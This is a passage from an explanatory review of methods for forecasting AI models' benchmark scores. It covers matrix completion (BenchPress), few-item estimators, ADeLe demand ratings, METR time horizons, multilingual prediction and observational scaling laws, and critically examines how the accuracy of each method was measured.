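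Both figures are probably too optimistic for a new model. The researchers used the same matrix to choose the five benchmarks and to measure the error, so the choice partly reflects chance features of those scores. They warn that anyone with a different matrix should repeat the search.

The scores on the five chosen benchmarks also counted as predictions with zero error. The matrix has 31 scores per model on average, so for a model that has taken all five, about 16% of the errors are automatically zero. The overall median then falls at about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

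The BIG-bench study shows that benchmarks chosen for other purposes can be poor predictors. BIG-Bench Hard contains 24 tasks that its makers picked for their difficulty. Random sets of 16 tasks predicted a new model family's other scores as well as those 24 did, and so did a set of eight tasks that Ye and colleagues found by trying 5,000 combinations.

### Predicting later models

The main test let BenchPress use newer models' scores to predict those of older models, which a real forecaster cannot do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore also tested it on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they revealed a few randomly chosen scores and predicted the rest, using other models' scores only if those models came out earlier.

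| Revealed scores | Median error for the typical model (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Revealed scores again counted as zero error, which can greatly lower the reported error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores, so revealing ten left 11 to predict. The median of 21 errors is the eleventh smallest, and because ten were zero, the median was the smallest of the 11 real errors, reported as 0.5 points. The three models with more than 60 scores each, which ten zeros affect much less, had errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points. The typical error on scores that BenchPress had to predict is therefore probably well above 2.57 points. The drop in error from one revealed score to five is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because few of those errors are automatically zero.

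The test also excluded any hidden score for which BenchPress gave no usable prediction. BenchPress has no mean or standard deviation for a benchmark that no older model has taken, so the results are little evidence of how well it predicts scores on benchmarks introduced at the same time as the new model.

### Language models as a comparison

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. Each prompt gave the visible scores of the model being predicted and of the five models most similar to it, along with those five models' scores on the target benchmark. One version of the prompt used the real names of models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with labels such as "Benchmark A".

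| Predictor | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with real names | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 with hidden names | 4.70 |
| BenchPress, which does not use names | 4.63 |

Without model and benchmark names, GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress, so most of the useful information was in the scores. Adding the names reduced its error by about a quarter. They may have helped GPT-5.5 reason about what a benchmark tests and how good a model is, or remember the hidden scores, which were all public. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and only the reasoning would help with a new benchmark. A later competition tested language models' guesses on hidden benchmarks.

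### Which scores are hard to predict

Errors differed about fortyfold between the easiest and the hardest models to predict. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the matrix and checked whether the predictions got worse. They also compared errors across models and benchmarks with different features. Eight factors made a clear difference on both of their error measures. A score is harder to predict if:

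- models' scores on the benchmark vary widely;
- few models have taken the benchmark;
- no other benchmark has closely related scores;
- the model has few scores of its own;
- no other model has a closely related pattern of scores;
- the model is weak;
- it is not a reasoning model;
- the matrix contains only much older models.

Removing every benchmark on the same subject as the target made no detectable difference, and neither did removing every model from the same developer. Benchmarks helped when their scores correlated strongly with the target's, whether or not the subjects matched.

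Such correlations can be misleading in a sparse matrix. The median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest partner. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and picking the closest of more than a hundred candidates has a fair chance of turning up a high correlation by luck. Scores on GDPval, the test of professional tasks, had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on WideSearch, a test of web search, across five models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that all five were leading models that differed mainly in general strength, so the correlation does not show that the two tests measure similar skills.

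### Prediction intervals

BenchPress also estimates how far to trust each prediction. A separate statistical model predicts the size of the error, which gives the cell a *risk*. The model uses how much 15 versions of the prediction disagree and how much support the matrix offers, such as the number of scores in the cell's row and column. Keeping only the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk reduced the median error from 4.6 points to 1.83.

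The researchers turned risks into intervals by dividing the error on each calibration cell by its risk and finding the value that 90% of these ratios did not exceed. Suppose that value is 2.8. A prediction of 71.5% with a risk of 5 points then gets an interval of 2.8 × 5 = 14 points on either side, from 57.5% to 85.5%. This procedure, called *conformal prediction*, produces intervals that contain the true score about 90% of the time if new cells resemble the calibration cells, but cells from a new kind of benchmark may not.

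The 90% intervals were typically 27 points wide, and the 80% intervals about 20 points. So although the median error was 4.6 points, many errors were much larger. The intervals would often be little help in choosing between two systems five points apart, although errors that affect both systems equally would not change their order.

### The need for scores on the target benchmark

Like Epoch AI's capability scale, BenchPress cannot predict results on a benchmark that no system has taken. It needs other systems' scores to find the benchmark's mean and standard deviation, and the two numbers that describe how the benchmark relates to the rest of the matrix. Its tests therefore cover new systems on old benchmarks, but not new benchmarks with no scores.

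Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how prediction accuracy changes as a benchmark's first scores become available. They took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, set aside 10 scores from each as targets, and revealed 5 to 20 of the others.

| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Typical width of an 80% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
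| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 |

With five revealed scores, the median error was only about a point higher than with 20, although the intervals were much wider. Most of the improvement came from going from five scores to ten. The revealed scores were chosen at random, but the first systems tested on a real new benchmark are often the strongest available, so their scores may give a poorer estimate of the benchmark's mean and spread.

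### Predicting a benchmark from a few of its items

A forecaster who can run the new system on a few of the target benchmark's items can use those results to estimate its score on the full benchmark. The simplest estimate is the pass rate on a random sample. Other methods also use older models' results on every item, either to choose informative items or to adjust the estimate.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. They split the models into *source models* and *target models*. The methods could use the source models' results on every item, but the target models' results on only 50 items. In one test the split was random, so the targets resembled the sources. In the other, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets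 were the strongest 30%.

| Method, using 50 items | Average error, similar models (points) | Average error, stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory with selected items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were similar, regression on 50 items predicted the full score more accurately than the plain pass rate on 100 items, which had an error of 3.3 points. The regression was fitted on the source models to estimate how results on the 50 items related to the full score. Searching 10,000 samples for the best items reduced the error by only another 0.2 points, so choosing the items carefully mattered much less than modelling how they related to the full score.

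On stronger models, the same regression had almost three times the error of the plain pass rate. Testing more items did little to reduce the regression's error. With 200 items, it was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the pass rate on a random sample. An error that stays large as the sample grows suggests a systematic bias. A likely cause is that the regression was fitted to weak models, none of which had a full score as high as the new model's, and this kind of regression also pulls its predictions towards the average of the models it was fitted to.

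### A corrected estimator

Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from general statistics, *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, that avoids this bias. For each target model, it fits a regression on the tested items that predicts the model's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. It then uses the regression only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. If n of the benchmark's N items are in the sample, the estimate is

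sample pass rate + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

Suppose a system passes 60% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 60% on those 50 items and 54% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. The estimate is 60% + 0.95 × (54% − 60%) = 54.3%. Only the difference between the two predicted averages matters, so an error that shifts every prediction equally cancels out. If the regression finds no useful pattern and predicts the same value for every item, the estimate is the pass rate on the sample.

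On stronger models, the corrected estimator was more accurate than the plain pass rate on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced error by only 12.6% on average. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, testing about 15 more random items would have reduced error by the same amount. On similar models the reduction was 30.4%, equivalent to testing about 50 more items. With a sample of 200 items, the reduction on stronger models fell to 2.3%.

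Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each target model passed and failed the same items as the source models, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Nearly every method was less accurate for models with low agreement. Even the corrected estimator helped less with these models, because other models' results did not predict well which items they would pass. Only the plain pass rate was unaffected, since it does not use other models' results.

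These failures do not necessarily conflict with BenchPress's results on later models, because the two tests differ. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, every target was stronger than every source model. The later models in the BenchPress test included small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano, and the matrix often held older models of similar strength. BenchPress also became less accurate when the researchers removed closely matching models or left only the oldest ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that they did not design BenchPress to predict a much stronger model from weaker models alone, and that methods based on scaling trends suit that problem better.

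### Ranking systems with a few items

A small sample of test items may rank systems well enough even if it estimates their pass rates poorly. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used results from several hundred open models on four benchmarks and compared random samples with four ways of selecting items.

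With only ten items, the best method, Anchor Points, could reliably rank models that were at least 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. It groups items on which models tend to perform alike and takes one from each group. Random samples of ten items did much worse, needing a gap of 20 points on MMLU. With about 250 items, random samples did about as well as selected ones on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could rank models two points apart.

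Anchor Points also shows that a method can be better at ranking models than at estimating their scores. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, its method estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling did, but it ranked pairs of models with similar scores more reliably.

How useful a small subset is depends on the systems being compared. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no subset of 25 items could reliably rank pairs that close. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of two points to rank a pair reliably, and 21% of pairs were within two points. Buyers often need to rank systems with such close scores, because they usually compare systems of similar size and price.

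A subset of items selected using old results could also predict rankings well on the old items but poorly on new ones. To check this, Yauney and colleagues split each benchmark in half, selected a subset from one half, and used it to predict how models would rank on the other. Both halves came from the same source and the researchers divided the models at random, so the test covered only new items of the same kind and familiar types of model. Subsets selected from a benchmark as a whole ranked models almost as reliably on the new half as on the old one. Reliability was slightly lower on the new half when the researchers selected items separately for each subject within a benchmark, and it fell least for Anchor Points.

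## Experiments that predict from the content of new tasks

Matrix completion cannot handle a cold start, in which the new test has no results to show how hard it is. A forecaster therefore has to judge difficulty from the items themselves. Researchers have tried using ratings of the skills an item demands, the time people take to complete it, and features of its text or language.

### The ADeLe demand scales

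Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method that uses ratings, in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

The method rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe or want. Five cover knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have already appeared in books, in tests or online, and *volume* reflects how long a competent person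 would need to read and complete it. A 19th number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

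Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they tied levels to how rare the necessary ability is among people. A random group of 1,000 people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level 3 item, which means about three people in every thousand can answer it. The group is ten times larger for each further level. The researchers used this as a rule of thumb when writing the scales, drawing on education statistics.

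GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, it received the item and a guide that described every level and gave three examples of each. It reasoned step by step before choosing a whole number.

GPT-4o rated a medical question about a 58-year-old man at level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and level 4 for knowledge of natural sciences. It gave level 3 to verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and level 2 to quantitative reasoning. Five scales were at 0, including spatial reasoning and knowledge of social sciences. The predictor uses only these levels and the question's unguessability, not its wording.

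### Checking the ratings

Five of the paper's authors rated 900 items by hand, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They then discussed every item where their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

The authors measured agreement with an index that equals 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The human raters' agreement averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the scales much as the authors do, but weaker evidence about how outsiders would apply them.

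GPT-4o and the human raters sometimes gave very different ratings. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues list a question about the results of fertilisation. The human raters rated its demand for knowledge of applied sciences at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4, perhaps because GPT-4o counted biology as an applied science. Irrelevant changes to an item had little effect on GPT-4o's ratings. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, its new ratings had an agreement of 0.92 with its old ones.

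### Ability profiles

A system's *ability profile* consists of one ability for each of the 18 scales. To find the ability for a scale, the researchers compare the system's pass rates at each level of demand. Most items place demands on several scales, so failures are hard to interpret. A system that fails the medical question might know enough natural science but too little medicine. The researchers therefore count an item towards a scale only if the item has no higher level on another scale. The medical question counts towards applied sciences, where its level is 5, but not towards natural sciences, where its level is 4.

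They then fit a logistic curve to the share of items the system passes, which falls as the level rises. The system's ability is approximately the level at which it passes half the items. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in knowledge of natural sciences was 4.3, based on 3,785 items.

This number does not depend on how many items a benchmark has at each level. Llama passed 62% of the 3,785 items. If the benchmark contained hundreds of copies of every level 5 item, Llama's pass rate would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

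Ability estimates above 5 are less reliable. The strongest models still passed many items at level 5, so the data do not show where their pass rates would fall to half. To complete the curve, the researchers assumed that every system would fail every item at an imaginary level 20, and they gave that point as much weight as all the real data combined. Estimates of 6 or 7 therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

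### Training a predictor

ADeLe's main predictor is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each system on each item's 19 numbers and whether the system had passed it, without using the ability profile. One tree might first check whether the demand for applied sciences is above 3, and then whether the unguessability is above 75%. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability of passing. To predict a pass rate for a new benchmark, a forecaster would use a language model to rate every item, then run the ratings through the forest and average the probabilities.

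Training takes about four seconds per system on a laptop processor. But the system must first answer the rated items, so the method can predict results on a new benchmark only for systems that have already been tested.

The supplement also tests a formula that does use the profile. For each scale it calculates

chance of meeting the demand = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

Llama's ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and the medical question's demand of 4 give a 57% chance of success. If Llama's ability in applied sciences were 4, the demand of 5 would give 27%. The formula then takes a kind of average of the results for all 18 scales and the chance of guessing correctly, with extra weight on low values. This reflects the idea that one serious weakness is often enough to cause a failure.

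### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks

The researchers used *AUROC* to measure how well the predictions separate passes from failures. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of passing to a random item the system passed than to a random item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Because AUROC compares items for a single system, it does not show how well the method ranks systems. The researchers also calculated calibration error.

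The researchers hid the results for either random items, all the items of one task, or all the items of one benchmark. For comparison, they trained two predictors on the text of the questions. One was a random forest that used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, fine-tuned to predict whether a system would pass.

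Each cell in the table gives AUROC and then calibration error in percentage points. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Hidden results | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.838 / 1.1 | 0.805 / 3.2 | 0.840 / 4.3 |
| Whole tasks | 0.811 / 2.4 | 0.740 / 4.7 | 0.788 / 7.5 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 / 3.8 | 0.480 / 11.4 | 0.692 / 12.1 |

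The results for demand ratings come from the *Nature* version, except for the calibration error on random items. That number and the results for the other two predictors come from the preprint.

On randomly hidden items, the fine-tuned model separated passes from failures as well as the ratings did. The ratings were clearly better on whole hidden benchmarks, where a predictor can no longer rely on wording or topics seen in training. The word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing there. One possible reason is that hiding an easy benchmark lowers the average pass rate of the remaining items, and hiding a hard one raises it. A predictor that has learned little beyond this average will then give easy items a lower chance of passing than hard ones.

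The results also varied between systems. In the preprint, AUROC fell from 0.88 on random items to 0.83 on hidden benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drops partly to a shortage of very hard items. Because o1 had passed 84% of the items, there were relatively few failures to learn from.

Microsoft Research's article *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 on random items, which is not the share of correct predictions and does not come from a test on new tasks.

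A predictor with a calibration error of 3.8 points can also be off by more than that on a new benchmark's pass rate. Suppose a predictor gives the system a 60% chance of passing each item on two benchmarks of equal size, and the system passes 75% of one and 45% of the other. Calibration across the pooled items is perfect, but each predicted pass rate is off by 15 points.

Real benchmarks may be harder to predict than these were. The researchers began with 21,996 items and removed more than a quarter of them. They removed most of these because GPT-4o judged them inaccurate, subjective or ambiguous, or because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. A forecaster could screen a new benchmark's questions in a similar way, but the benchmark's published pass rate would still include the faulty questions.

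### The value of 18 scales

A forecaster could ask a language model how hard each question is. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rate every question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and training a random forest on that rating alone.

| Information about each item | AUROC, random items | AUROC, hidden benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.747 |
| Six of these 19 features | 0.811 | 0.742 |
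| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.699 |

The full set beat the single rating by 0.109 on random items but by only 0.048 on hidden benchmarks. Its advantage in calibration was larger, with an error of 3.8 points on hidden benchmarks compared with 9.0 for the single rating. Calibration matters more than the order of the items to a forecaster predicting a pass rate.

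Six features predicted performance on hidden benchmarks almost as well as 19 did. They were unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, logical reasoning, forming new concepts, identifying relevant information, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The researchers chose these six for their importance in the same data, so other features might matter more in a different collection of benchmarks.

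The formula based on ability profiles had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 10.6 points across the rated items. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.838 and a calibration error of 1.1 points on random hidden items. The profile is easier to interpret than the forest, but it predicts the level of a system's scores much less accurately.

### Whether the scales depend on the systems tested

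Factor analysis and item response theory estimate abilities from many systems' results together, so adding new systems can change the estimates for old ones. Zhou and colleagues say that ADeLe avoids this problem. This is true of its ability profiles, because a system's curves use only its own results and the levels come from written guides. Testing a sixteenth model would therefore leave the other 15 profiles unchanged.

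The profiles can still change with the choice of items. Suppose nearly all items with a high demand for logical reasoning also require advanced mathematics. A system that reasons well but knows little mathematics would then appear weak at both. According to the supplement, the method of selecting items for each curve creates this kind of dependence. A reduced set of 6,179 items gave nearly the same profiles as the full set, but it came from the same 20 benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also depended on existing systems, because the researchers included only benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's level scored below 75%.

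The choice of rating model matters less, provided the model is reasonably strong. On hidden benchmarks, ratings by DeepSeek-V3 gave an AUROC of 0.739, close to the 0.747 with GPT-4o's ratings. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave 0.714. Among the systems tested, GPT-4o's results on random items were the easiest to predict. This is probably not because GPT-4o was also the rater, since its results were still the easiest to predict when the other two models did the rating.

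The relation between a task's demands and a model's success differs between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important feature for predicting the success of Llama models, but it was not among the top ten for a group of small DeepSeek reasoning models. A predictor trained on one system may therefore not work for another.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. The oldest, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it, and the strongest was o1 at its low reasoning setting. Current models would fail fewer of the items, so their failures would be harder to predict from this collection. The researchers propose adding harder items and a second guide that divides level 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. The items are text questions with definite answers, so the results are weak evidence about performance on long tasks that require tools.

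### Human completion time

METR's time horizons rest on a single measure of difficulty that suits longer tasks: the time a person needs to complete them. With the horizon set at a 50% success rate, the chance of success falls with the logarithm of the human time:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon / human time)))

This is the logistic model with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The slope is how much the logit changes each time the task length halves or doubles. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so its logit is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the system should pass it about 77% of the time. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so its logit is −1.2 and the system should pass it about 23% of the time.

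To predict the pass rate on a benchmark, a forecaster calculates the chance of success on each task and averages the results. If 60% of the tasks take people 30 minutes and 40% take eight hours, the predicted pass rate is 0.6 × 77% + 0.4 × 23%, or about 55%. Using only the average time of 3.5 hours would give 38%, so here too the forecaster needs the whole spread of difficulties.

This method works for tasks that no AI system has attempted, because people can time the tasks or estimate their length. If a forecaster believes that a two-hour task takes four hours, the predicted chance of success falls from 50% to 35%. An error on one task matters little, but a consistent error across a benchmark shifts the prediction for the whole benchmark.

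The horizon and slope must also hold for the new tasks. If the system's horizon in a new field is 30 minutes instead of two hours, its chance of completing a 30-minute task is 50%, not 77%. If the horizon is the same but the slope is only 0.3, the system's chances on the 30-minute and eight-hour tasks are 65% and 35%.

### How far the time relation carries over

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely the time a task takes people matches its difficulty for AI systems. It uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from models' passes and failures on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. It then compares these estimates with METR's records of how long its tasks take people who know the field but have not seen the task before.

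The logarithm of human time and the estimated difficulty had an R² of 0.81 on METR's tasks, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This supports using human time as a measure of difficulty, at least across a range of lengths as wide as METR's, which runs from single computer operations to AI research and engineering projects. Human time would probably explain less of the variation in difficulty on a benchmark whose tasks all take between one and four hours.

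Liu and colleagues also used the line fitted to METR's tasks in reverse, to infer human times for other benchmarks from the models' results. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times rose across the four broad time bands that human annotators had assigned. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the time the first person or team took to solve the challenge. The R² on Cybench was lower, at 0.45, and the comparison excluded challenges that no model had solved.

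BRIDGE needs models' results on new tasks before it can estimate their difficulty, so its ability to infer human time does not solve the cold-start problem. It also provides some evidence on whether one curve fits different kinds of work. Liu and colleagues plotted success against the inferred human time and found much steeper curves for METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than for GDPval and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

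When a system's curve is flatter than METR's slope implies, pass rates predicted with that slope are too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, even if the horizon is correct. The GDPval curve could be flatter partly because Liu and colleagues had a language model grade the answers. The human times they used for these two benchmarks were also inferred, so the plots do not show how well measured times would predict success.

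METR has extended its analysis to other fields by estimating, rather than measuring, how long tasks take people. Liu and colleagues object that these estimates depend on assumptions specific to each benchmark, and that these assumptions grow more fragile as tasks become more varied and open-ended.

### Estimates from descriptions

Timing people is expensive, so a forecaster might ask a language model to read each task and estimate how long a person would take. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each prompt contained a task description, background information and reference points for different levels of difficulty.

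On Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. A forecaster who used these estimates in METR's formula would therefore predict pass rates that were too low. Results on a few tasks of known length could reveal the overestimate and allow the forecaster to correct for it. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates were too close together and did not separate the longer tasks well. This error is harder to correct because the estimates have lost some of the differences between tasks.

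Park and colleagues have studied forecasts of scores from a description of the benchmark alone, without any of its items. A description can give the subject and format of a test but leave its difficulty vague. For example, OlymMATH has an easy and a hard version, both with olympiad-style mathematics problems. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy version and 13.3% on the hard one.

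ADeLe's ratings of the actual problems reflect this difference. Zhou and colleagues found that most easy problems were at about level 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, while more of the hard ones were at level 4. The model's ability was close to these levels, where its success curve is steepest, so a modest rise in demand could lower its score sharply. For much weaker or much stronger models, the same rise could lower the score by less than ten points. They offered this to explain known scores, not as a forecast.

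### Predicting scores in a new language

Translating a test creates a simpler kind of cold start, because the underlying problems stay the same and only the language is new. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions from features of languages in this setting. It used 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages, with 20 versions of each template in every language. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models and adapted details such as currencies and units.

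The researchers ran open-weight AI models on the problems and fitted a statistical model to the results. In this model, the log-odds of a pass are a sum of effects. Some effects come from features of the AI model, such as its size and whether its reasoning mode is on. Others come from features of the language, such as how many web pages use it and how much its grammar differs from that of English. The sum also includes terms for the difficulty of each template and for differences that the features do not explain.

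The number of web pages had the largest effect of any language feature. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of that number added 0.77 logits, enough to raise a 50% pass rate to 68%. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance lowered a 50% pass rate to about 44%.

To test the statistical model's predictions, the researchers hid one language at a time, refitted the model to the other 14 and predicted the results in the hidden one.

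| What they predicted | Error from features alone (points) | Error with results on 10 templates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The average score of all models in the language | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| One model's score in the language | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Predictions from features alone had errors 63% and 39% lower than a simple average did, which implies that the simple average was off by about 9 and 10 points. A language's features can therefore give a useful estimate of how hard the language is for AI models, even when no model has been tested in it.

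The language features are much less informative about which models will struggle. Adding them to a predictor based on model size removed 92% of the unexplained variance between languages, but only 23% of the variance specific to a particular model in a particular language. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, although its size and the features of English implied 75%. Several large models also did far worse than predicted in Estonian. Such differences can change how models rank from one language to another, and a forecaster who knows only the features will miss most of them.

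Predictions for stronger models also need to allow for changes in the effect of language. Larger models and models with reasoning turned on had smaller performance gaps between languages with many web pages and languages with few. A forecaster who applied the gaps of small models to a large one would therefore underestimate its performance in languages with few web pages. The gap associated with grammatical distance showed no clear change with model size.

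Adding a few results from the new language corrected some of the errors. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that one model's score in one language has a standard error of about 2.3 points with 100 templates; with ten, it would be about 7. Combining ten templates with the features reduced the typical error to 4.2 points, so the features were still useful after testing had begun.

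## Forecasts checked against later models and results

Researchers can test a method by hiding existing results for a benchmark or language and predicting them. In a *back-test*, they hide results from after a chosen date and predict them with a method fitted to earlier results. The test of BenchPress on 27 later models was a back-test. In a *recorded forecast*, someone publishes the prediction before anyone knows the result.

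Recorded forecasts are stronger evidence than back-tests because hindsight cannot affect them. A researcher running a back-test can try several methods and keep the one that best matches the later results. The choice of questions can also depend on what happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which concerns AI agents that forecast world events, describes a test whose makers wrote its questions from articles that reported the outcomes. A back-test of AI scores has a similar problem if it uses only benchmarks that are still popular, since nobody knew beforehand which ones would last.

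Recorded forecasts are rarer than back-tests because the forecaster must wait months or years for a result, and someone must still be running the same benchmark under similar conditions by then. A back-test can check hundreds of predictions at once.

The natural baseline for these forecasts is *persistence*, which predicts that the next score will equal the latest one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that, on LiveCodeBench, the average error of persistence was 45.1% lower than that of predicting the average of all earlier scores. For monthly predictions, methods that modelled the trend did better still. A dated forecast should therefore at least beat persistence.

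### Observational scaling laws

A *scaling law* relates a model's performance to its size or to the computation used to train it. Fitting one normally requires several models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this by using scores on standard benchmarks in place of computation. Their method has four steps:

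1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. They used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Reduce each model's scores to three principal components, which captured about 97% of the variance. The first is close to an overall average and captured nearly 80%.
3. Use weaker models to fit a curve from the components to scores on a harder task.
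4. Calculate a stronger model's components from its standard scores and read its predicted score off the curve.

The curve is a sigmoid, the same S-shape as in the Rasch model:

predicted score = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + b₃C₃)))

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the model's components, and the fitting procedure sets the values of a and the three weights. The method predicts how a model with given scores on easy tests will do on a hard one. It cannot predict how good next year's models will be, because the fourth step needs the stronger model's standard scores.

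Small errors in the data can change a forecast a lot when every model used for fitting is weak. Suppose only one component matters, and models with values of 0 and 1 on it score 2% and 12% on the hard task. The curve predicts 48% for a model with a value of 2. If the weakest model had scored 3% instead of 2%, the prediction would be 38%.

Ruan and colleagues first back-tested the method by fitting it on 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and predicting the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included word puzzles and arithmetic on which earlier studies had reported sudden jumps in ability. When many more models were plotted, the jumps looked like steep but smooth curves, and the components predicted them much better than training computation did. A similar test on agent tasks also gave accurate predictions, but it held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one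 benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, far larger than any model used for fitting. The predictions remained accurate for the tasks with apparent jumps in performance. For GSM8K under different prompting methods, they call the forecasts reasonable, although those for simple prompting were "a bit off". All of these forecasts were more accurate than predictions based on training computation.

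This is good evidence that the relation between tests held for new models of the same general kind. But the check covered only four months and ended before reasoning models became common.

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applied the idea to six AI systems that repeatedly tried to improve their performance on 18 physical tasks. The average of four public capability measures ranked the systems in the same order as their best scores on these tasks. For every pair of systems, a method fitted on the other four correctly predicted which of the two would improve faster. Because six systems form only 15 overlapping pairs and the researchers already had the results, this is modest evidence that such forecasts can predict how systems rank. It is not evidence that they can predict how well each system will perform.

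### Back-tests based on training computation

Researchers can also predict a new model's scores directly from computation, without any results for that model. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this on 36 model sizes from 11 model designs. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the smaller models' scores and used it to predict the larger models' scores. For overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, the average error was about six percentage points when the larger models used ten times as much computation as the models used for fitting. The error grew as this gap widened, and predictions based only on very low-scoring models were unreliable.

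Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than the overall score, in which tasks that improve sooner than expected offset tasks that improve later. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. The six-point figure is therefore not reliable for a particular skill.

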